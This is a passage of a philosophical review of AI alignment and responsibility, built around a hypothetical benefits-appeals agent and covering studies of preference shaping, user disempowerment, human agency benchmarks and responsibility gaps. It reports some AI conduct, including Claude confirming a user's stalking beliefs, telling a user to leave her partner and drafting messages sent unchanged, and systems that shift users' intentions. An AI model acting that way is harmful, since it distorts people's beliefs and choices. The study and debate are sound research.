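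In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make human and ecological flourishing the target. They compare current alignment research with twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on illness before some psychologists began to study what makes a life go well. Flourishing includes health, meaning, character and close relationships, and its details vary between cultures. They recognise that a system built to promote flourishing could easily become paternalistic, so they want users and communities to decide which goals it pursues. One user might choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, while another might authorise her assistant to keep her to long-term goals when she is tempted to give up. They also want many legitimate centres of oversight, with audits and ways to resolve disputes.

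This account covers who decides in more detail than the others do, and the oversight bodies could hold developers to account. But the authority it gives users is mostly over their own lives. Someone who picks an assistant to help her exercise more owes nobody an explanation, but the head of appeals picks goals for a system that decides other people's cases, so she still owes the applicants an explanation, however freely she chose those goals.

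### Preferences that AI systems change

The accounts so far mostly concern which values a system should serve. *Constructive Alignment* examines how the system changes those values while serving them. It describes preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals and commitments to abstract values, and the layers often conflict. People also partly construct their preferences by choosing. After choosing between two options, they often come to value the chosen one more highly, especially if they had no clear preference at first.

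An officer who is unsure about the benefits agent at first might come to prefer its recommendations after a year, partly because she has approved so many of them. Her satisfaction would then be poor evidence that the agent serves the preferences she had before.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes treating alignment as a control problem, in which designers regulate how a system influences people's preferences over time. The resulting values should be coherent and well informed, people should endorse them on reflection, and the system should stay within limits on manipulation and leave people empowered. The aim can't be to prevent all influence, since schools try to teach children fairness and health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Somebody therefore has to distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation, and these criteria don't specify who. This question is more pressing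 than it was for preference satisfaction, because whoever sets the limits also affects what people will want later.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic. The paper calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

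Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs above a forest she cares about. Or it might draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

A transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, in three forms:

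| Form of potential | What it involves | A pattern among severe cases | Conversations rated severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The conversation could give the user false beliefs | Claude confirms a user's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies are stalking him | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to Claude | Claude calls a user's partner toxic or abusive and tells her to leave | Less common, but above 1 in 10,000 |
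| Action distortion | The user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to Claude | Claude writes romantic messages that the user appears to send unchanged | Less common, but above 1 in 10,000 |

A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's. This is a generous standard on a four-level scale, since it counts a mild rating as agreeing with a moderate one.

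Severe cases are rare, but at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was more common in conversations about personal matters. Sharma and colleagues found it in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about healthcare and wellness, but in under 1% of those about software development.

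They also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, but no cases of actual value judgment distortion. In the action distortion cases, some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may not return to the same conversation to say so, and someone with a false belief may never notice.

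#### What users approve of

Users seem to like many of these conversations. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had apparently acted or judged against their own values, probably because the signs of this often include regret.

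Moderate and severe potential became more common in this sample during 2025. The reasons are unclear. The kinds of people who leave feedback may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

If people approve of answers that disempower them, training on their approval could make the problem worse. To test this, Sharma and colleagues used a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They prepared 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then had the preference model pick the best answer from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering answers among its picks hardly changed as the sets grew, which suggests that the model did little to favour or disfavour them.

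That is mildly reassuring about one preference model on one set of unrealistic prompts, but it also means ordinary preference training may do little to reduce disempowerment. The grader that labelled the answers was also noisy, sometimes treating identical advice differently depending on whether Claude had added a phrase like "but you know best".

The approval ratings also need careful interpretation, because users choose whether to leave one and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more empowering answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a weakness of short-term feedback or "a robust human desire to defer".

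Their two explanations have different implications for the two conceptions of alignment. If users would reject these answers on reflection, someone who wants AI to satisfy informed preferences has the same reason to object as Sharma and colleagues. If users really do want to defer, the preference-satisfying conception gives developers a reason to let them. On the accountability-preserving conception, whether developers should let them depends on the decision. A user may be free to let Claude choose her hobbies, but an official is not free to let it make decisions for which she is accountable to the public.

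#### Fit with one's values is not accountability

*Who's in Charge?* examines single transcripts from one company's assistant. Even a perfect version of the study would measure how well people's beliefs, judgments and actions fit reality and their own values, not whether they answer for what they do. Suppose a woman sends her brother a cruel message that Claude wrote and that she would never have written herself. She is disempowered by Sharma and colleagues' definition, but her brother is still entitled to ask her why she sent it.

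Conversely, suppose the head of appeals sincerely values fast decisions, knows exactly how accurate the benefits agent is, and lets it decide everything. Her beliefs are accurate and her actions fit her values, so she is not situationally disempowered, although she no longer decides any appeals. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deference isn't inherently a problem on their definition. A low rate of disempowerment would therefore be a good sign about people's relationships with their assistants, but a tribunal could learn very little from it about who is in charge of the office.

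### Agency as the target

For other researchers, the target should be people's ability to act. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that a system that tries to do what people intend will tend to change their intentions, because some intentions are easier to satisfy than others. It could do this without lying, coercing anyone or seeking power for itself. People might still feel in control, because the feeling of choosing is an unreliable guide to what caused a choice.

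They illustrate this with simulations in which a learning system recommends actions to a simulated person. Small random biases in the recommendations can grow until the person effectively has fewer choices. When the system could also affect the person's values, it changed her goals drastically, even though its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences on her. They suggest a hard limit on how far AI systems may influence values. The simulations show that this could happen, but not how strong the effect is among real people.

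People presumably intend to keep their agency, but an AI system that changes people's intentions could change this one too. Mitelut and colleagues therefore want designers to make preserving agency a separate, primary objective, with its own penalty for any loss of agency.

Their proposal aims to protect human agency, but it would shift some authority from people to AI systems. They think AI systems, not people, must increasingly judge which interactions would reduce people's agency in the long run, because people can't predict the effects of a superhuman system's actions. They even consider it feasible that safe AI systems that choose goals for people would serve them better than systems that follow the goals people choose. An agent that judged how much discretion the head of appeals needs, and then protected that amount, would preserve her agency, but the agent would have the authority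 to decide how much she needs.

#### A benchmark for agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. It tests whether an assistant asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating the user's values, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning and maintains social boundaries. It has 3,000 simulated queries, and a language model scores the answers by deducting points from a maximum of ten. In one test, a statistics student asks for help but doesn't want a direct explanation. An assistant that asked guiding questions got ten points, and one that explained everything got none.

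Sturgeon and colleagues found low to moderate support for human agency across 25 language models. Strengths varied by developer. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation. More capable models were not consistently more supportive. For some of the answers, the researchers also compared the automated scores with scores from 468 people. They warn against treating the benchmark as an objective measure or a leaderboard, because definitions of agency are disputed and some users reasonably prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question.

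The test about important decisions comes closest to measuring decision authority. A simulated user asks the model to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says she will act on the answer. The model scores well if it leaves the decision with her. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that present models shouldn't make such decisions after a single message. This assumption may become harder to defend as models improve, unless there is some further reason for people to decide for themselves.

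The test of value manipulation shows how supporting agency can conflict with accountability. Simulated users have odd but harmless values, such as caring more about palindromes than money, and the model loses points if it steers them towards money. That scoring makes sense when the user is choosing how to live. But suppose the head of appeals wants to favour applicants whose surnames are palindromes. An assistant that faithfully supports her values would increase her ability to shape the future, and she would have no acceptable reason to give the applicants she refused.

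#### Measuring empowerment

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, use a mathematical measure of how much a person can affect what happens. Researchers originally defined empowerment for a single agent as

$$\text{Empowerment}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I(a; s' \mid s)$$

Here *s* is the present situation, *a* is a sequence of actions, and *s*′ is the situation that results. The mutual information, *I*, is how much someone would learn about the result by finding out which actions the agent took. The formula takes the largest value of *I* over all ways of choosing actions, so it measures what the agent could do, regardless of what she does.

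Suppose the head of appeals can allow or refuse an appeal, and her decision always takes effect. She has one bit of empowerment over the result. If she can choose among four awards, she has two bits. If a faulty computer reverses one in ten of her allow-or-refuse decisions at random, her empowerment falls from one bit to about 0.53. If the agent's decision takes effect whatever she does, she has none.

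An assistant can raise a person's empowerment without knowing what she wants, by helping her reach situations where she has many choices. Ellis and colleagues apply this idea to programming assistants, which often write past the point where the programmer should choose. Empowerment is hard to compute directly, so their method, Empower, relies on how predictable the text is. A language model estimates the probability of each successive piece of text in a human-written program. They then train the assistant to write the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold.

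For instance, the next four pieces might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The first three have a combined probability of about 0.65, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.19. With a threshold of 0.25, the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop, because the fourth is probably a real decision for the programmer.

In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions. Participants accepted its suggestions at a 31% higher rate and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In a separate test on difficult coding problems, another language model simulated the programmer. Its success rate was on average 192% higher with Empower than with an assistant that had ordinary training on examples.

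These are good results from a small study and a simulation. They show that an assistant can be more useful by doing less, but not that empowerment is valuable apart from preferences. Ellis and colleagues present empowerment as a stand-in for the person's unknown reward in an assistance game, and in their user study they asked people which assistant they preferred. Predictability is also an imperfect guide to which decisions should be left to a person. The officer may refuse a certain kind of appeal so routinely that a language model can predict the refusal almost perfectly, and an assistant trained in the same way would fill it in for the officer.

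### Options without anyone to answer

A person can have many options and still not be accountable for how they use them. Suppose the benefits agent gives the head of appeals fifty settings, explains the effects of each and carries out her choices perfectly. She can allow or refuse any appeal, but no tribunal reviews her decisions, she doesn't have to give reasons, and applicants can't find out who she is. She would score extremely well on the empowerment formula. She would still be unaccountable even if an assistant also helped her understand the cases, respected her values and left every important decision to her.

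An advocate of agency might say that this example is unfair, because a person with so much control can answer for the results. That is partly right. If the agent's decision takes effect whatever the head of appeals does, it is hard to see how she could answer for a particular refusal, although she might have to explain why she accepted a powerless job. The empowerment measure could help identify an officer whose authority exists only on paper. But being able to answer for the results doesn't give her a duty to do so, or give anyone else the standing to ask her to.

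Accountability can reduce an official's empowerment. Suppose a tribunal reviewed every appeal and replaced any wrong award with the one the law requires. The final award would be the same whatever the head of appeals decided, so her empowerment over it would be zero, yet she would still have to explain her mistakes. Real tribunals hear only some cases and make errors, which leaves her some influence. But an agent that aimed only to maximise her empowerment over awards would still have a reason to keep cases away from the tribunal.

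The obvious remedy is to count the applicant's agency too. A right of appeal gives her a way to change the result, so an AI agent that served everyone's agency would have a reason to protect that right. This proposal is better and would rule out some of the worst offices, but it doesn't require a person to hear the appeal. If a second AI agent corrected the first one's mistakes as reliably as a human tribunal would, the applicant would have just as much power to change the result, and someone who cared only about her agency would have no reason to prefer the tribunal.

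## Whether AI leaves harms for which nobody is responsible

Suppose the benefits agent keeps learning from the tribunal's rulings on its past decisions. For a few weeks, most appeals with letters from a newly opened clinic happen to fail, so the agent starts to treat the clinic's letters as weak evidence. It therefore refuses a woman's valid appeal, and she goes two months without money. The company that built the agent had tested it thoroughly, and the head of appeals had no warning. It is hard to say whose fault the refusal was.

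A harm leaves a responsibility gap when nobody meets the conditions for being responsible for it. Many philosophers deny that such gaps exist. If harms like this one do leave them, that might seem a strong argument for the accountability-preserving conception, but we may learn little from them about an AI system that causes no harm.

### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary machines. The operating manual describes what a machine will do, so an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else because of a flaw, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, so someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

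Machines that learn while they are in use don't fit this scheme. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. In another example, a robot dog learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a small child. These machines learn by trial and error, so they have to make some errors in order to learn.

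With a step about the machine itself, which Matthias does not argue for, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot control or predict what it learns to do.
3. So they are not responsible for harm that results from what it has learned.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
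5. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias doesn't think society can give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot handle tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis. He concludes that morality and law will have to deal with the gap.

The encyclopedia article *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists control and knowledge among the conditions for responsibility that most analyses share. It is less clear that makers and operators always fail to meet them. Matthias says that people cannot supervise a machine that knows more than they do or works too fast for them, and he mentions a cancer-diagnosis system meant for places with no experienced pathologist to check its results. But officers decided benefits appeals before the office used the agent, and any of them could still read a file and check a refusal. If nobody does, that is because the office chose to save the time, so it can't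 use the resulting lack of control as an excuse.

Still, an office that checked every decision would gain little from using the agent. Some refusals will go unchecked, and some of those will be wrong in ways nobody expected.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it has a reason for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot had done this, it would be a war crime.

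The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander who sent the aircraft looks like a better candidate for responsibility, since an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unreliable. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence but don't determine its actions, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold her responsible.

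As for the aircraft, Sparrow argues that someone can be morally responsible only if punishing them makes sense, and that punishment requires the ability to suffer. People could destroy the aircraft or restrict what it does, but it is hard to imagine the aircraft suffering as a result.

He then adds a moral premise that Matthias does not use: a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, because combatants owe their enemies at least that much. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

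Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible themselves. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, uses the same example against him. If a child soldier kills civilians, most people would say that the officer who armed the child is responsible. That seems right, but arming a child is a grave wrong, while using an accurate agent to decide benefits appeals may not be wrong at all. The officer's responsibility therefore does little to show that the head of appeals is responsible too.

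### Four kinds of gap

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI can also weaken other forms of responsibility, even when it doesn't learn. They distinguish four gaps, and the benefits office could have one or more of them.

| Gap | What is missing | An example in the benefits office |
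|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong, given what she intended, knew or controlled | The agent refuses a valid appeal for a reason that nobody could have foreseen |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | An officer signs a refusal letter and cannot tell the applicant what it is based on |
| Public accountability | Public officials' ability to explain their actions to a public forum | The contractor keeps the agent's workings secret, so the office has nothing to tell the tribunal |
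| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and who are able and motivated to fulfil it | The engineers think their job is to speed up decisions, and that wrongful refusals are someone else's problem |

Large bureaucracies had culpability gaps long before AI, because so many people contribute to each decision. Public accountability gaps have a more specific cause. Officials who met citizens in person used to have considerable discretion, but digital systems move much of it to programmers and data analysts, many of whom work for private companies and whose work the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

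An office can close one of these gaps without closing another. If an inquiry finds that an engineer skipped a test that would have revealed the problem with the clinic's letters, there is someone to blame. But if the contractor still won't disclose how the agent weighs medical evidence, the tribunal can't find out why the agent refused the woman's appeal.

Or suppose the contractor discloses everything, and the head of appeals explains the mistake to the tribunal, reverses the refusal and pays the arrears. She has publicly accounted for the decision, even if the inquiry finds that everyone took reasonable care and nobody deserves blame. But the officer who signs the letters may still be unable to explain them to applicants, and the engineers may take no interest in wrongful refusals.

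### Responsibility for choosing to deploy

A common reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for things they set in motion and then cannot control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but she knew the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knows, or should know, that it may kill civilians, even if she can't predict when or where. The chapter concedes that a responsibility gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

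In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2024) also trace responsibility to users. They argue that nobody should have the freedom to act unless they can recognise other people's right to that freedom and be blamed for violating it. Machines can't do this, so a machine that acts for a user must be exercising a right the user has lent it.

Suppose the head of appeals expects about 2 in every 100 of the agent's refusals to be wrong. Matthias dismisses statistics like this because they don't guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. But the head of appeals needs this one, because she is choosing an error rate when she decides whether to use the agent. She is therefore responsible for running an office that makes about that many mistakes, though she isn't necessarily to blame for them. If 4 in every 100 of the officers' refusals were wrong, she has halved the rate by using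 the agent, whereas the driver put cyclists in danger for her own convenience.

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, distinguishes attributing a harm to people from blaming them for it. She attributes the harm to the people who chose to delegate a task to the system, including those who designed and approved it for that task, even if they could not foresee the harm. They deserve blame only if they were negligent, ignored moral values when they assessed the risk, or had no purpose that justified taking it.

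Some harms would then result from people's actions without anyone being to blame. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, think society already accepts this for bridges, which occasionally collapse although everyone took proper care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the comparison assumes people can set standards of reasonable care for AI as they have for bridges, which is the point in dispute. This is a fair objection for now, but it gives people a reason to develop such standards and doesn't show that a responsibility gap will remain once they have.

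The more lasting difficulty is that people may be able to answer for using a system but not for a particular thing it did. One of Porter's examples is a care-home robot that helps residents stand up. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders. The manager may be unable to say why it pulled so hard, but she can explain why the home uses such robots and how it chose this one. The head of appeals can give the benefits applicant the same kind of answer. But the applicant wants to know why the office refused her appeal, and the reasons for using the agent would be the same whatever it had decided.

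### When many people contribute

Responsibility can also be hard to assign when many people were involved. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, an assistant boatman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship had design faults. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that several people were responsible for the disaster, and that the difficulty was working out each person's share. An investigation can reduce that kind of uncertainty, but it can't find a responsible person if there isn't one. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) proposes replacing the single concept of a responsibility gap with two, called epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

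Sometimes, though, nobody inside an organisation seems to have done anything blameworthy. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) point out that an organisation's procedures can lead it to a decision that none of its members supports. Suppose three managers at the benefits office vote separately on whether the agent is accurate, whether it is secure and whether applicants can easily appeal. The office will adopt the agent if all three votes pass. Each manager votes no on a different question, so every vote passes two to one, and the office adopts an agent that all three managers would have rejected.

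The philosophers David Copp and Philip Pettit argue that in cases like this the organisation itself is to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks agree that organisations are often moral agents, because they can recognise moral reasons and act on them. But they don't think an organisation is to blame just because nobody else is. One that could respond only to its own interests would be no more blameworthy than a small child. They would also look beyond the people who took the decision to those who set up the conditions for it, perhaps whoever designed the office's poor voting procedure.

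If the office itself is responsible, there is no responsibility gap in the strict sense. But the applicant may still have no person to turn to, in which case the office fails under the accountability-preserving conception.

### Holding the machine responsible

Sparrow's argument against punishing machines would not apply to a machine that could suffer, but he doubts that one will ever exist. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats the question as more open, and describes a scientist who gradually replaces a person's cells with microchips that do the same work. It isn't obvious that the person would stop feeling pain. But the ability to feel pain isn't enough for moral responsibility, since nobody holds a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase. Porter thinks that future systems might learn to act out of concern for others and then share a little of the responsibility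 with the people who deployed them, although no system met that condition when Porter was writing.

Even if people could build a robot that could be punished, using it in war might defeat the purpose of replacing soldiers, which is to avoid deaths that matter morally. Sparrow points out that if a robot's suffering mattered enough for punishment to make sense, its death in battle would matter too.

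Lawmakers could make an AI system a legal person without assuming that it feels anything, as they already do with companies. The benefits agent might then hold an insurance policy that pays applicants when it makes a mistake. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that such proposals for "electronic personhood" risk "legal solutionism". Lawmakers may underestimate the importance of human moral responsibility, or recognise it but not say how people's practices should change along with the law.

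Making the agent a legal person could also lead people at the benefits office to overlook their own responsibility. If the agent's insurer automatically paid the woman the benefits she was owed, the office might close the case before anyone asked whether the agent had also refused the clinic's other patients.

Making an AI agent a legal person doesn't have to leave a public accountability gap. A company is a legal person, and courts can still question its directors. Lawmakers could likewise require a named official to appear before a tribunal whenever the agent's decisions are in question. But then the official would be closing the gap, and she could do that just as well if the agent were not a legal person.

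### Taking responsibility by an act of will

Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, assumes for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist and asks whether people can close them just by saying that they take responsibility. A patient who consents to an operation gives the surgeon a permission that the surgeon didn't have before, and perhaps someone can take responsibility for harm in the same way.

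Kiener rejects Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, under which a military commander accepts in advance that she will be liable to blame and punishment for any harm her autonomous weapons cause. He argues instead that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI, either before or after it happens. In *AI and Responsibility*, he goes further and argues that many people are already answerable for such harms, so the real difficulty is an abundance of responsibility.

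Answerability seems better suited to this than blame. A head of appeals who took every reasonable precaution doesn't become guilty by saying she is. But she can commit to explaining what happened, apologising and putting it right, so that the woman who lost two months' money has someone to ask. Officials do much the same when they take over a colleague's cases.

Taking responsibility works only if somebody is willing to do it. The office could make answerability a condition of the job. But the head of appeals doesn't learn why the agent refused the appeal, or gain the power to reverse the decision, just by taking responsibility. Without that knowledge or power, she may have little to offer the applicant except an apology.

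### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there are no responsibility gaps and that this debate is about the wrong problem. In their view, either nobody deserves blame for a harm, or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame.

*Artificial agents* also argues that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. It defines a gap as a case where blame is fitting but there is nobody to blame. If blame is fitting, though, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do something impossible. So blame can't be fitting when there is nobody to blame.

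This argument succeeds against their definition, but someone who believes in responsibility gaps can define a gap differently. A village can need a doctor even when no doctor is available. Perhaps there can be a need, in the same sense, for someone to be responsible for a harm, even when nobody has a reason to blame a particular person.

Their explanation of why people believe in responsibility gaps is more persuasive. People mistakenly assume that someone must be to blame for every bad outcome, and they overlook indirect blame. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is to blame for having got into the car. People can also be indirectly to blame for what someone else does, for example if they sabotaged that person's car.

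Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also object to the idea that if a human would deserve blame for an act, somebody must deserve blame when a machine does the same thing. Sparrow encourages this idea by saying that a human pilot would face a war crimes charge, and Johannes Himmelreich makes the comparison part of his definition of a responsibility gap. But a machine that can't respond to moral reasons is more like a young child than an adult, and when a young child does something terrible, there may be no one to blame.

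On this view, the refusal based on the clinic's letters may just have been an accident, but the agent could still have been too dangerous to use. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call it a control gap when nobody has enough control over a system to keep its risk morally acceptable, whether or not anyone is to blame. More precisely, the machine's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, which is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them.

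Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare a drunk driver with a careful one who has an accident because the sun was in her eyes. Both may cause the same injury, but only the drunk driver exposed other people to an unacceptable risk. The acceptable level of risk can also differ between people and machines. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that a control-gap account would permit any machine that makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that machines may have to meet a higher standard, because we forgive some flaws that are part of being human. So an agent that gets 2 refusals in 100 wrong might have a control gap even if human officers got 4 in 100 wrong, for instance if engineers could easily halve its errors and haven't done so.

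There are four ways to close a control gap. People can make the machine a moral agent, give its operators the means to intervene and a proper understanding of what it does, add safety barriers, or restrict the conditions in which it works. The benefits office might let the agent decide only simple cases, or keep paying existing claimants until their appeals are over, so that a wrong refusal does less damage.

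Sparrow's argument leads to a ban on autonomous weapons, whereas a control gap is a reason to reduce the risk from an unpredictable system and may not require a ban. The gap also gives people a duty to act before anyone suffers. Regulators who approve an agent that is too risky fail in that duty even if, by luck, the agent never refuses a valid claim.

But control gaps give a weaker reason to keep people in charge than responsibility gaps seemed to. If engineers could make the benefits agent safe enough through better design and safety barriers, they would close its control gap without giving any officer authority over its decisions. A defender of the preference-satisfying conception can welcome such a fix, because people want their benefits system to be safe.

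### When no harm has occurred

When the agent correctly refuses an appeal, there is no wrongful harm for which someone should be responsible. Matthias's argument therefore can't show what is wrong with the accurate office where there is nobody to ask. At most, it shows that nobody is responsible for some of the few mistakes the office still makes. A defender of the preference-satisfying conception can answer that the office should make even fewer.

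A control gap requires an unacceptable risk but not actual harm. Suppose the law on disability allowances will change in January, and nobody can make the agent apply the new rules. The office may have a control gap in December, even though every decision so far has been correct. If the agent will reliably notice the change and adjust to it, there is no control gap, though the applicant still has nobody to ask.

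Sparrow's moral premise comes closer to supporting her. He thinks someone must be responsible for every death in war, including lawful ones. A dead soldier's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were, even if the weapon worked as intended and the killing was legal. A refused allowance is much less serious than a death, so the same entitlement may not apply. But if it does, it applies to correct refusals as well as mistaken ones.

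The wider set of gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe can also exist without harm. Engineers who take no interest in wrongful refusals lack active responsibility even in a month when there are none. Public officials have to account for correct decisions as well as mistakes. If the tribunal asks why the agent refused an appeal and nobody at the office can explain, the office has a public accountability gap, even if the agent had good reasons.

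But if the agent itself can explain the refusal to the tribunal, the two conceptions of alignment disagree about whether anything is still missing. An argument about who is to blame for harm can't settle that disagreement.

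## Why it might matter that a person decides and answers

Suppose the agent at the benefits office now decides appeals better than any officer could. It gives each applicant its real reasons in plain language and responds to all the tribunal's questions, but no person makes the decisions or answers for them. Several philosophical arguments suggest that something is still missing, even if the agent makes no mistakes. Not all of them require a human officer on every case, and there is also a good argument that nothing important is missing.

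### Someone who could have decided otherwise

A refusal can change an applicant's life, so the office owes her a justification. One argument is that the justification has to come from someone who could have decided differently, because otherwise her reply couldn't change the decision. If she objects that the officer overlooked her second diagnosis, the officer can see that she is right and change the decision.

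But a good agent can do this too. It would have allowed the appeal on different evidence, and it can reopen the case when she mentions the diagnosis. It may do so more reliably than an officer who decided a week ago and doesn't want to look careless. The agent qualifies if "could have decided otherwise" means only that the decision depends on the reasons. If it means having free will, philosophers disagree about whether even officers qualify.

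But an officer can also answer for a decision as a fellow citizen. She lives under the same laws as the applicant and can feel ashamed of a refusal. She can come to think the rule is unjust and resign rather than keep applying it. The applicant can resent or forgive her. Losing all this seems to matter, but it is hard to say how much, and not everyone would feel the loss, since some applicants would rather not explain their illness to a stranger who might judge them.

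The office also owes explanations to people who never apply. Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that those who govern through opaque computer systems must explain their decisions to the political community as a whole, because reasonably competent citizens must be able to work out whether their rulers govern legitimately and with proper authority. Lazar says this duty complements the individual right to an explanation that the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends.

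*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that a public decision fails a basic test of democratic legitimacy if the authority cannot connect it to the facts and rules in a way that the people affected can follow. Even an accurate system can fail this test. But the paper doesn't require a full account of every output, only a public framework that gives reasons ordinary people can understand. An agent that explains itself well could provide much of this, but its explanations can't give anyone the right to put it in charge.

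### The right to govern

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) takes governing to mean settling on, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution or community. He thinks we should ask what rulers use their power for, how they use it, and whether they have the right to hold it. Good results answer only the first question.

Suppose one woman governs three other people and always aims at their good. If no procedure limits her, they are still at risk of wrongful interference. If she alone decides what their good is, they are not her equals, and the four are not governing themselves together. Fair procedures would help, but Lazar thinks that even a benevolent ruler who follows them is authoritarian unless the people she rules have democratically authorised her power. One of his examples is Facebook's Oversight Board. Its decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable,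 but its authority comes from one company's unilateral choice.

Lazar makes the same complaint about AI companies that align their models with human values. He thinks this at best improves what the models do. The companies choose the values, and the models then interpret principles that overlap and conflict, so he concludes that the models also exercise power over their users. Something similar could happen at the benefits office. If the law grants an allowance for a "substantial" impairment, somebody has to decide what counts as substantial. After ten thousand appeals, the agent's reading of that word is in effect an office policy that nobody voted for, even if it is an excellent one.

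Rulers can even govern without giving orders. Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual world whose designers have made it impossible to break the rules. Residents can't steal from or assault one another, so they don't need laws or punishments. We can still reasonably ask what gives the designers the right to decide which actions are possible. An office could exercise a little of this power with an online form that has no box for certain illnesses.

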